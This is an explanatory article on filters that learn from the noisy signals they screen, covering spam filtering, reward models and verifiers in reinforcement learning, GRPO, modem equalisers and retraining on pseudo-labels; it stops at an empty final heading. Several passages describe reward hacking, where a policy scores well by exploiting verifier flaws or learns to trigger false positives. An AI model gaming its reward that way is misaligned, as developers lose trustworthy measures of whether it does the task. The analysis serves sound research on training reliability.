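# Filters trained on the noisy signals they screen: when the feedback loop corrects errors and when it entrenches them

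## What a self-trained filter is and how its feedback loop runs

A self-trained filter is a component of a learning system that screens a noisy signal and also learns from it. It may be a program that discards mislabelled training examples, a model that scores another model's answers, or an ordinary spam filter. It accepts, rejects, weights or scores items, and its outputs help determine the data it learns from next. This feedback loop can remove errors, because a model that fits the general pattern in its data may override individual mistakes. The loop can also preserve a mistake if the filter learns it as part of the pattern and passes it into the next round of training.

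Spam filtering is a familiar example of this loop. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) describes how large mail services such as Yahoo! Mail and Gmail let users mark messages as spam or not spam, then use these labels to train the filter. The training is supervised, which means the program predicts a label for each example and adjusts its internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to the label it was given, whether that label is correct or mistaken.

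Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite error rates of 3 to 7% among people whom researchers explicitly asked to sort messages. They suspect that labels from a "report spam" button are less accurate, since the usual assumption is that every unreported message is good mail. Under that assumption, when the filter delivers a message and the user doesn't report it, the filter's own verdict comes back as a label, which closes the feedback loop. Even so, the best spam filters have lower error rates than the labels used to train them.

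The loop has a source that supplies the signal, a filter that screens it, and a learner that trains on the filter's verdicts. In spam filtering, the users are the source, and the classifier that sorts the mail is both filter and learner. In other loops, the learner is a second model. A loop can also have an outside check, which is information about correctness whose errors do not depend on the filter or on any model it trains. The TREC 2005 corpus, a collection of messages from the Enron investigation, gave spam researchers such a check. The organisers labelled the messages carefully against a written definition of spam, and web users later labelled the same messages independently, with 6.7% errors.

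Cormack and Kołcz use simple arithmetic to show why such a check matters. Measured against labels that are wrong 6% of the time, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to err on 5.5 to 6.5% of messages, and a filter with a true rate of 1% on 5 to 7%. A filter scores at the low end of its range when its mistakes fall on mislabeled messages, so the worse filter can appear to be the better one.

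### Three arrangements of the loop

The simplest self-trained filter starts with a fixed set of labelled examples, some of them mislabelled. Brodley and Friedl, whose method Cormack and Kołcz summarise, trained classifiers on such a set, then removed examples whose label a confident classifier contradicted or on which several classifiers disagreed. Models trained on the remaining examples tended to be more accurate, at least when the noise was moderate. The filter learns from the same noise it has to find, but the damage it can do is limited because it only removes examples and never adds any.

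A filter can also label its own training data. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, can automatically train its learning component, using high-scoring messages as examples of spam and low-scoring ones as examples of good mail, with no user involved. As a precaution, the score used to select these examples excludes the learning component's own rules, so a message does not become a spam example merely because that component already rated it as spam. Mistakes in the remaining rules still enter the training data. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction used as a training label a "pseudo-label", and they call a self-trained model's tendency to grow more confident in its own mistakes "confirmation bias".

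In some loops, the filter's verdicts train a separate model, the policy, which produces the outputs that the filter judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version for simulated robots and Atari games, in which three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in its environment and learned to raise the score it received from a learned reward predictor, which is the filter in this system. People watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. The predictor learned to fit all the comparisons so far, and its updated scores then trained the policy. The filter therefore judges, and learns from, behaviour that its own earlier verdicts helped to shape.

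*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term co-evolution for systems in which at least two components adapt together and keep reshaping each other's further changes. Two systems in the survey, RL Tango and CoVerRL, pass data around the same loop but train their verifiers on different signals. RL Tango trains its verifier on whether the final outcomes were correct. CoVerRL is designed for cases without labels and trains its verifier on the majority vote among the answers, so its loop receives no outside information.

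### How a policy learns from verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, a filter returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward outputs more likely. The policy has no example answers to copy, so training optimizes only for the filter's scores, including the mistaken ones.

Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score qualities that no rule can compute, such as helpfulness. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, in which people choose between two responses to the same prompt and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of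 two points means 88%. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other.

A verifier judges whether an output is correct. It can be a simple program, such as those DeepSeek-AI (2025) used to train a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*, which checked the final answers to mathematics problems with a rule and ran code against test cases. It can also be a model trained on solutions labeled "correct" or "incorrect" to estimate the chance that a new solution is right. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task. It did use them for general helpfulness, but in the final training stage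 it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

Many of these systems update the policy with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, needs an extra model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with a comparison inside a group. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names the two as the main methods now in use. One GRPO update runs as follows:

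1. The policy writes several answers to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*).
2. The filter scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

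Suppose the filter accepts one answer out of four. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If the accepted answer is a false positive, the update makes a wrong answer more likely and the other three less likely, though any of those three may be right. If the filter accepts all four or rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the policy update.

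Most versions of this training can include a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the KL term is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The number β sets the strength of the charge. Lambert derives the best policy under this objective: take the reference probability of each output, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, accepted outputs gain on rejected ones by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.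 A strong penalty thus limits how far a false positive can spread, and it holds back real improvement by the same factor.

Use of the penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* describes it as the standard protection against overoptimisation, in which further training on a learned reward keeps raising the reward while true quality falls. DeepSeek-AI set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift from a recent policy rather than from the original one. Some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), while other work finds that a well-designed one improves both reasoning and stability.

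### False positives, false negatives and J

A filter can fail in two directions. It can accept a wrong item, a false positive, or reject a right one, a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong items that it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right items that it rejects. The true positive rate, the share of right items that it accepts, is one minus the false negative rate. If good mail counts as right and spam as wrong, then spam in the inbox is a false positive. (The spam literature uses the term the other way round, for good mail in the junk folder.)

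Youden's index, J, puts the two rates into one number:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If acceptance earns a reward of 1 and rejection 0, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.3, and J is the gap between them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the 0.3 that both kinds of answer share and leaves only the gap to learn from. A perfect filter has a J of 1, an uninformative one has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong items more readily than right ones has a negative J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under random errors the sign of J determines whether a policy learns or unlearns.

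When a system turns accepted answers into training labels, the same J can produce mostly good labels or mostly bad ones, depending on how many of the screened answers are right. Given 1,000 answers of which 500 are right, the same verifier accepts 400 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so 73% of what it accepts is right. Given harder questions, with only 100 right answers in 1,000, it accepts 80 right answers and 270 wrong ones, so only 23% is right. J also doesn't show in which direction a filter errs. A filter that accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones also has a J of 0.5.

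Both rates also depend on what counts as right. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is sound reasoning, a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive.

### Random, systematic, shared and exploitable errors

Two filters with the same J can have quite different effects, depending on where their errors fall. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends on nothing about the item except whether it is right. A verifier that flips one verdict in ten by chance makes random errors, and its error rates stay the same however the policy changes. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the item, which a model can learn. For example, a checker might reject correct answers in an unfamiliar format or accept any number close enough to the true one.

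Human labels contain systematic errors too. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studies messages that one user could reasonably call spam and another good mail. Such disagreements are concentrated in particular kinds of message. Cormack and Kołcz report an earlier comparison in which people's labeling mistakes damaged spam filters more than synthetic noise did. In that comparison, a classifier that handled the synthetic noise well did only moderately well with people's mistakes. Human errors may do more harm because they are concentrated in particular kinds of message.

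A shared error is a systematic error that the signal and the filter both make. The filter cannot detect it because the two agree on that item. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh in effect ran one turn of the loop with a different learner. They trained a new filter using only an existing spam filter's verdicts, errors included, as labels. They predicted that the new filter would improve on the old one if it treated the old one's errors as noise, and would otherwise reproduce them. The table gives results for two of the existing filters, with J calculated from the published rates. Within each group of three rows, the thresholds are set so that every filter blocks the same share of good mail.

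| Source of the labels | Filter under test | Spam missed | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Commercial desktop filter | 6.64% | 0.927 |
| Desktop filter | Naive Bayes | 0.29% | 0.991 |
| Desktop filter | Logistic regression | 5.98% | 0.934 |
| – | SpamAssassin | 16.70% | 0.831 |
| SpamAssassin | Naive Bayes | 18.86% | 0.809 |
| SpamAssassin | Logistic regression | 31.36% | 0.684 |

The desktop filter recognised spam by comparing messages with a database of earlier reports, so its errors had little obvious connection with the words in a message. Naive Bayes, a simple method that adds up the evidence from separate words and fragments, removed nearly all of these errors. Logistic regression, which finds whatever best separates the two labels, learned them. Whether a filter removes or learns the errors in its training labels therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the errors.

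SpamAssassin relies partly on text patterns, which a new filter can learn easily, and neither learner matched it. The comparison is imperfect because SpamAssassin also missed far more spam to begin with. But naive Bayes had evidently learned something that SpamAssassin lacked, because adding their scores cut the missed spam to 9.13%.

A policy changes in response to its reward, unlike mail screened by a research filter. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough to collect the reward for it. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of right answers, and accepts a wrong answer only if it has a particular feature. While 2% of the policy's wrong answers have that feature, the false positive rate is 0.02 and J is 0.78. If training raises the share to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 0.90 and J falls to −0.10, even though the verifier is unchanged.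 Egashira and colleagues note more generally that systematic error rates can shift during training as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the errors.

A turn of the loop can therefore change both the filter and the items that reach it. A test on last month's items would measure only the change in the filter, so the test for any such loop should be whether, after one turn, the filter is better or worse at telling correct items from incorrect ones among those it now receives.

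## Receivers and classifiers that learn from their own decisions

Engineers studied this loop decades before anyone filtered spam. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown, unchanging pattern that occurs at random times in noise. The machine learns either from a teacher who supplies the right answers or from its own output.

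With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector, a matched filter ("filter" in the electrical sense), which compares the incoming signal with a copy of the pattern. Without a teacher, it converges to a different detector, but Scudder showed that this one performs almost as well "in any practical case".

A simplified calculation, with a single number in place of the pattern, shows how a machine can miss the optimum and still perform almost as well. Suppose each reading is 1 when the pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the pattern is present half the time. The best threshold is 0.5, which gives an error rate of 15.9%. An untaught machine sets its threshold at half the average of the readings it has accepted. That average is biased upwards because it leaves out patterns that noise pushed below the threshold,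 and downwards because it includes some readings that are only noise. The biases only partly cancel, so the average settles at about 1.12 instead of 1 and the threshold at 0.56. The error rate rises only to 16.0%, because it hardly changes with the threshold near the best setting.

Scudder's assumptions make this an easy case. The pattern stays the same, and the machine's decisions have no effect on what arrives next.

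### The decision-directed equaliser

Modems brought the same substitution into everyday equipment. A modem sends data over a telephone line as a series of symbols, each taken from a small set of agreed values. The line distorts the signal, so each symbol spills into its neighbours. The receiver corrects this with an equaliser, which computes a weighted sum of the most recent samples. The right weights depend on the line's distortion, which the receiver does not know in advance. On lines carrying 4.8 or 9.6 kilobits per second, according to Mazo (1980) in *Analysis of Decision-Directed Equalizer Convergence*, the sender usually begins with a short training sequence that the receiver already knows, and the receiver adjusts its weights until its output matches that sequence.

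After the training sequence, the receiver has no known symbols to compare with. It rounds each output to the nearest symbol and uses that decision as if it were the symbol sent. Engineers call this decision-directed operation. It lets the equaliser follow slow changes in the line while real data are flowing. The update is

w ← w + μ(d − y)x,

where x is the received sample, w the weight, y = wx the output, d the decision and μ the step size. (With several weights, x and w are lists of numbers and y is the sum of their products.) During the training sequence the known symbol takes the place of d, and the rest of the rule is the same. The equaliser and its rounding step are thus both filter and learner, and each decision is a pseudo-label.

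The simplest example has one weight, the symbols +1 and −1, and a line that transmits them unchanged, so x is the symbol sent. If w is positive, every decision is right and the update becomes w ← w + μ(1 − w), which moves the weight towards +1. If w is negative, every decision is wrong and the update becomes w ← w + μ(−1 − w), which moves the weight towards −1. The table shows both cases with μ = 0.5, where the measured error is the distance between the output and the decision.

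| Updates | Weight, starting at 0.1 | Weight, starting at −0.1 | Measured error in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.775 | −0.775 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.8875 | −0.8875 | 0.1125 |
| Limit | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At −1 the receiver inverts every symbol, and its measured error is zero. It cannot detect the inversion from that error, which is the same in both columns at every step. It cannot detect it from the outputs either, because a correct receiver would produce the same outputs if the sender had transmitted the opposite message. If we count +1 as the right item, J is 1 throughout the first run and −1 throughout the second. The loop has changed only the size of the output and has not corrected any decisions.

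A receiver could detect the inversion from a single known symbol. Modem designers could also make the inversion harmless with differential encoding, which carries the message in the changes between successive symbols. Inverting every symbol does not affect those changes.

### Solutions that are stable and wrong

Inversion is a special case because the wrong solution mirrors the right one exactly. With more than two symbols, the loop can also settle on weights that garble the message. Farrow (1984) worked through an example with 16 symbols in the AT&T patent filing *Technique for decision-directed equalizer train/retrain*. Each symbol is a pair of numbers, and each number is −3, −1, 1 or 3.

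Suppose the equaliser's output is only 0.4 times the correct size. A 1 then comes out as 0.4 and a 3 as 1.2, and the receiver rounds both to 1. The error d − y is 0.6 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The update multiplies each error by x, which is three times as large for the second, so the two contributions are 0.6 and −0.6. These cancel on average, so the weights stop changing. The receiver then continues indefinitely to read every 3 as a 1, which makes three out of four symbols wrong.

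The starting point decides whether this happens. Without noise or rotation, any starting gain below two-thirds leads to 0.4, because a 3 then comes out below 2 and the receiver rounds it down. Above two-thirds, the receiver rounds it correctly and the gain moves to 1. At 0.4 the measured error has a mean square of 0.2 for each number, whereas under inversion it is zero. But the update follows only the slope of the error, which is zero at 0.4. Farrow noted that chance runs of symbols soon move the weights out of shallow minima of this kind, but that the minimum at 0.4 is so deep that waiting for such a run would take far too long.

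Mazo had warned that when a receiver starts up using its own decisions, those decisions may be so unreliable that the weights may not reach their correct settings. Papadias and Slock, in *On the Decision-Directed Equalization of Constant Modulus Signals*, traced much of the difficulty to symbols of different sizes. In a four-level case, they found five points where the average update is zero, whereas Sato's older method had one. Closed regions surround the minima of the decision-directed error, making it hard to escape from a false minimum.

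They also found in a simulation that decision-directed updates could open a receiver's closed "eye", contrary to the common view among engineers. The eye is closed when interference alone can push outputs across a decision boundary. The simulation used four symbols of equal magnitude that differed only in phase. The supporting theory is narrower than this result might suggest, because it assumes an infinitely long equaliser, no noise and a continuous range of phases, and covers only one class of possible resting points.

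Receivers that start well have a firmer guarantee. Macchi and Eweda (1984), in *Convergence analysis of self-adaptive equalizers*, proved that the loop converges to a perfect equaliser if one exists, there is no noise, and the eye meets a condition at the start. Starting well matters even more for equalisers that use earlier decisions to predict interference and subtract it, because one wrong decision disturbs the next. *Blind adaptation of decision feedback equalizers* reports that these equalisers can also get stuck in local minima.

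### How many wrong decisions the loop can absorb

When the initial decisions are imperfect but not hopeless, the loop can correct errors because the right decisions influence the weights more than the wrong ones do. Nowlan and Hinton (1993), in *A Soft Decision-Directed LMS Algorithm for Blind Equalization*, measured how many initial errors the loop can correct for the symbols +1 and −1. They simulated 50 channels with different amounts of distortion and noise, and counted wrong bits before and after 1,000 updates. The ordinary loop halved the error rate when 10 to 12% of the bits were wrong at the start, but it stopped helping at 16 to 18%.

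For two equally common symbols with equal error rates, J is one minus twice the error rate, so the loop failed while J was still about 0.66. Rad and colleagues' result about the sign of J does not apply here, because a receiver's errors depend on the neighbouring symbols and on its weights rather than occurring at random.

The update rule also gives the most influence to the least reliable decisions, because it changes the weight in proportion to the error. An output of 0.9 is probably a +1, and its error is 0.1. An output of 0.05 could easily be either symbol, but the receiver rounds it to +1, so its error is 0.95. Nowlan and Hinton replaced the rounded decision with a "soft" one, in effect the average of +1 and −1 weighted by how probable each is. For an output y, the soft decision is tanh(y/σ²), where σ² is the estimated variance of the outputs around the true symbols. With σ = 0.5, an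 output of 0.05 now has a target of 0.20, and the error falls from 0.95 to 0.15.

When fewer than about 5% of the bits were wrong at the start, the two methods performed alike. On worse channels, the soft version kept helping until 32 to 35% were initially wrong, about twice the limit for hard decisions. Both limits are somewhat optimistic, because Nowlan and Hinton reported results for the step size that worked best on each channel, and finding it required the true symbols. Soft decisions don't help with inversion, because the formula treats positive and negative outputs symmetrically, so a receiver that starts on the inverted side stays there.

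### Remedies that add information and remedies that select

A known training sequence gives the receiver a fully independent check, because the receiver's weights have no influence on the symbols it expects. It removes both the inversion and the false solution at 0.4. But a line can change abruptly during a call, and the receiver then needs the sequence again. Farrow notes that the receiver must interrupt its own outgoing data to request it, and that where several modems share a central station, retraining one interrupts traffic with the others.

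Blind methods avoid the interruption by using the sizes of the symbols and how often each occurs, which the designer knows in advance, rather than the identity of each transmitted symbol. Godard's method, the best known, adjusts the weights to minimise the average of (|y|² − r)², where y is the receiver's output and r is a constant calculated from the symbol set. For Farrow's 16 symbols r is 13.2, and if the only fault is an output of the wrong size, the single minimum is at the correct gain of 1. A receiver at a gain of 0.4 therefore moves away from 0.4 and towards 1. Designers usually switch to decision-directed updates once the blind method has brought the weights close, because decisions then give a smaller remaining error.

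This is outside information too, but it is weaker than a training sequence because it constrains the outputs as a group and cannot confirm any particular decision. Since |y| is the same for y and −y, Godard's method cannot detect inversion, and designers have to use differential encoding or a known symbol to resolve the sign.

Farrow's own remedy, which uses no known symbols, is to skip the update whenever an output falls in a "null zone", a band of values between the inner and outer symbols. In the simplest version, the band covers outputs whose larger number, ignoring sign, is between about 1.2 and 2. At a gain of 0.4, every symbol containing a 3 falls in this band, so the receiver updates only on symbols made up of 1s. These come out too small, so the receiver raises the gain. Once the gain passes two-thirds, the 3s come out above 2, the receiver rounds them correctly, and they help to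 bring the gain to 1. A circular band also removes some of the shallower minima.

The null zone works because Farrow calculated where the false solution lay and placed the zone over it. Picchi and Prati (1987), in *Blind Equalization and Carrier Recovery Using a "Stop-and-Go" Decision-Directed Algorithm*, proposed a more general rule for deciding, at each step, whether the error is reliable enough to use. In their patent, *Adaptive blind equilization method and device*, the receiver calculates a second error, the difference between the output and a fixed reference value, and updates only if the two errors have the same sign. When the signs agree, the first error is more likely to have the same sign as the true error, which the receiver cannot observe.

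With a reference of 2.5, the rule also frees the receiver in Farrow's example. An output of 0.4 lies below both its decision, 1, and the reference, so the update goes ahead and raises the gain. An output of 1.2 lies above its decision but below the reference, so the receiver skips the update. In Picchi and Prati's simulations, the method started successfully with a closed eye and no training sequence. But it does not remove every false solution. *On the Convergence of Blind Channel Equalization* proves that both stop-and-go and ordinary decision-directed equalisers have false minima even when the equaliser is infinitely long. Godard's method has none of these, but every blind method can have others when the equaliser has a finite length, as all real ones do.

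The null zone and stop-and-go select among the receiver's own decisions. Their designers built knowledge of the symbol set into the band or the reference value, but the receiver gets no new information about the transmitted symbols while it runs. Confidence thresholds for pseudo-labels work similarly, discarding a classifier's less certain predictions. Selection helps when the decisions it keeps are more accurate than those it drops, so it cannot help the inverted receiver, whose decisions are all wrong.

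Applying stop-and-go to the one-weight example shows this. Suppose the reference is 1, the weight is −0.1 and the sender transmits +1. The output is −0.1, the decision is −1, and the reference on that side of zero is also −1. The two errors are identical, so the receiver makes this update and every later one until the weight reaches −1. One known symbol would be enough to reveal the inversion, though loops that can fail in more ways need more outside information.

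## When a filter becomes more accurate than its training labels

A classifier trained on randomly mislabelled examples is better able to correct errors than the inverted receiver, because it has to fit many examples with one rule and only the correct labels follow a common rule.

To see the effect in a small calculation, suppose each example has one coordinate equal to its true class, +1 or −1, and 50 others that are noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier has no information about which coordinate gives the class. It multiplies each training example by its given label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. To classify a new example, it multiplies the example by this average, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total.

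Now suppose the classifier is trained on 1,000 examples with 40% of the labels flipped. In the class coordinate, 600 examples push the average up and 400 push it down, so the average is 0.2. In the noise coordinates, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a combined length of about 0.22. A new example therefore scores 0.2 in the right direction, plus a random term with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The classifier is right about 81% of the time, although only 60% of its training labels were correct.

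### Retraining on the classifier's own predictions

*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (Das, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a classifier can improve further without new labels. In the paper's model, a gap separates two classes, and each label flips independently with probability p. An averaging classifier learns from these noisy labels and predicts a class for every training example. It then discards the given labels and averages again using its predictions, learning from its own decisions as Scudder's untaught detector did. The predictions are "hard", meaning the classifier keeps only the predicted class and not its confidence.

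In the example above, 82% of the predictions on the training set are correct, so the class coordinate of the new average rises from 0.2 to 0.64. If the remaining errors were random, the retrained classifier would be more than 99% accurate. But they aren't random, and by my simplified arithmetic it reaches only about 85%.

The shortfall arises because retraining replaces many random errors with fewer, systematic ones. The wrong predictions all come from the same chance tilt in the first average, and the second average reinforces that tilt.

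The learner's averaging also matters. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) warn in their survey *Self-Training* that a classifier that pseudo-labels everything at once ends up performing exactly as it did before. This is true of a learner that reproduces its own labels perfectly. The averaging classifier does not, so a second pass can change it.

The theorem gives conditions under which the second pass certainly helps. The flip probability p must be close to 1/2, and the number of examples n must satisfy, up to constant factors,

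d/(1−2p)² × log[d/(1−2p)²] ≲ n ≲ d²/(1−2p)²,

where d is the number of coordinates. The quantity 1−2p is the J of the labels.

The lower limit ensures that the first classifier's predictions are accurate enough to be worth copying. Its average has a class coordinate of about 1−2p and noise of length about √(d/n), and the two are equal when n = d/(1−2p)², or 1,250 in the example. Das and colleagues prove that every method needs this many examples, up to a constant factor, to become more accurate than its labels. The logarithm in the limit comes from the proof, which has to control the predictions for all n training examples at once. The requirement grows quickly with label noise. For 50 coordinates, d/(1−2p)² is 5,000 at p = 0.45 and 125,000 at p = 0.49.

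The upper limit may be an artefact of the proof. It also matters little in practice, because a first classifier trained on that much data leaves almost no errors to correct. In the example, the limit is 62,500, where the noise has shrunk to 0.03, compared with a class coordinate of 0.2.

The condition on p comes from comparing a lower bound on the first classifier's error with an upper bound on the retrained classifier's error. Both bounds fall exponentially, but the first exponent contains (1−2p)² and the main term of the second contains roughly 1−2p. At p = 0.45 these factors are 0.01 and 0.1, so the retrained classifier has a large advantage. With cleaner labels, the bounds no longer show which classifier is better.

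The width of the gap also matters, because halving it multiplies the lower limit by 16. In an illustration with 300 examples, 50 coordinates and 40% of labels flipped, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the gap was wide but left it at 68% when the gap was narrow. Even the successful case is far below the lower limit if the unknown constant is set to 1, so the limits show how the need for data grows but can't be used as numerical thresholds.

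### Keeping the items on which label and prediction agree

Full retraining discards the given labels, which still carry information. Consensus filtering uses that information by keeping only the items whose given label matches the model's prediction, then trains a new model on those items.

Das and colleagues tested this on labels that a privacy method had randomised. The table shows one setting for AG News (news articles on four topics) and one for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes).

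| | AG News | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Given labels that are right | 35.5% | 22.4% |
| Predictions that are right | 66.8% | 24.9% |
| Items kept | 32% | 11% |
| Kept items that are right | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Test accuracy after training on the given labels | 69.21% | 23.53% |
| Test accuracy after full retraining | 75.63% | 24.42% |
| Test accuracy after consensus filtering | 80.95% | 29.98% |

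Consensus filtering added 11.7 points on AG News and 6.4 on CIFAR-100, even though it discarded most of the data. It works because two independent witnesses rarely make the same mistake. If a prediction is right with probability a, a label is right with probability b, and errors spread evenly over K classes, the share of kept items that are right is

ab / [ab + (1−a)(1−b)/(K−1)].

For AG News this gives 76.8%, almost exactly the measured figure. For CIFAR-100 it gives 90%, well above the measured 76%, so the predictions and labels must share some errors. One likely reason is that the network had partly memorised the labels it was checking. Another is that the privacy method used for CIFAR-100 does not spread wrong labels evenly.

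A confidence threshold, which uses no second source of evidence about the labels, did worse. Retraining on the half of the CIFAR-100 predictions in which the model was most confident gave 24.99% accuracy, barely more than retraining on all of them.

Human mistakes are harder to filter than random ones. On a human-labelled version of CIFAR-100, consensus filtering raised accuracy by 2.2 points, from 55.47% to 57.68%. With randomised labels and almost the same starting accuracy, the gain was 3.7 points. The theorem covers neither result, since it assumes uniform noise and full retraining.

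*Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (Javanmard, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the best way to combine the model's predictions with the original labels. The method adds up the evidence from both instead of dropping items on which they disagree. A label that is wrong 45% of the time shifts the log-odds of a class by 0.2, while one that is wrong 10% of the time shifts them by 2.2. The method needs an estimate of p, the label error rate, and uses the original labels in every round.

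One test used photographs of two noodle soups, pho and ramen, with 45% of the labels flipped. The first model was 58.1% accurate. After one round, accuracy was 63.6% with consensus filtering and 60.5% with the new method. After ten rounds, it was 64.9% with consensus filtering and 76.6% with the new method, though the new method's result had a standard deviation of 6 points over three runs.

Their theory also predicts that repeated retraining moves accuracy towards a level set by the noise, the separation of the classes and the amount of data. A model that starts below this level improves, but one that starts above it gets worse, so retraining on poor labels can damage a model that was already good. If the classes are far enough apart, retraining cannot reduce the accuracy of a first model that is at least as accurate as its labels.

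### Early learning and memorisation

Even the averaging classifier memorises a little, because each training example contributes to the average that later scores it, which pulls its score towards its own label. In the 1,000-example calculation, the classifier is right on 87% of the correctly labelled examples but only 75% of the mislabelled ones. A large neural network can strengthen this pull until it reproduces every label and corrects none of the errors.

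In the CIFAR-100 experiments, at a somewhat lower noise level than in the table, an 18-layer network reached 44.5% accuracy before any retraining, and a larger, 34-layer one reached 37.5%. Both trained for 40 passes through the data, and the experimenters used 5,000 correctly labelled images to decide when to stop. Without those images, and with 100 passes, the larger network reached 26.0%. Consensus filtering then raised it to 30.5%, still below the 37.5% it reached with earlier stopping and no filtering.

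Stopping training early helps because a network usually learns common patterns before individual exceptions. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a version of this for a small network whose labels come from a simpler model. Each example contains two clues to its class and a patch of noise. The simpler model can use easy clues but not hard ones, so it assigns random labels to examples that have only hard clues. Given enough data, at some point in training the network's predictions match every correct label and differ from every wrong one.

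They attribute what happens next to an effect also seen in the equaliser, whose update rule gave the most influence to the least reliable decisions. In standard training, an example's influence shrinks as the network fits its label. Suppose the network favours the true class by a score of 3. An example with the right label then has an influence of 0.05, and one with the wrong label 0.95. If 10% of the examples have wrong labels, together they have about twice the influence of the other 90%, and the network begins to unlearn the pattern.

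Simulations agreed with this account, although Oh and colleagues have not proved that accuracy declines late in training. The simpler model was 85.1% accurate. Trained on 20,000 of its labels, the larger network became almost perfectly accurate, then got worse as training continued. With 2,000 labels, it fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but still beat the simpler model because the noise it had used to memorise the errors did not recur in new examples. With 75 labels, it also fitted every label but did no better than the simpler model.

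### The expansion condition

A model's labelling errors are never purely random, since the same input always produces the same mistake. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) found a condition under which a classifier can correct such mistakes. They call two examples neighbours if small changes, such as cropping an image or shifting its colours, could make them identical. Their condition, called expansion, holds for a class if every small group of its examples has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the group.

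Suppose the pseudo-labels are wrong on 10% of a class and c is 5. The neighbourhood of the mistakes then covers at least 50% of the class, including correctly labelled examples that make up at least 40% of the class. A classifier trained to match the pseudo-labels and to give neighbours the same answer would have to contradict these correct labels to keep the mistakes. There are at least four times as many correct labels as mistakes, so correcting the mistakes gives a lower training loss.

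The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in any class are wrong, that c exceeds 3, and that few neighbours belong to different classes. The new error rate is then at most

2/(c−1) × old error rate + 2c/(c−1) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples that a small change could carry into another class. If μ is zero, a c of 5 at least halves the error rate, while a c of 3 guarantees no improvement.

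Whether a classifier can correct its teacher's mistakes depends on where they lie, not how they arose. It can correct even systematic errors if they are scattered among correct labels. But if the teacher mislabels an entire isolated subtype, such as every photograph of one unusual breed of dog, the classifier has no similar, correctly labelled examples to learn from.

It is hard to check whether real data expand in this way, because the condition concerns all possible examples, not only those in the training set. Wei and colleagues used artificially generated images to argue that the condition is realistic. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) later gave a way to test a related condition on a finite sample. In that version, a classifier only has to give an example the same label as most of its neighbours, rather than all of them.

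### Strong students with weak teachers

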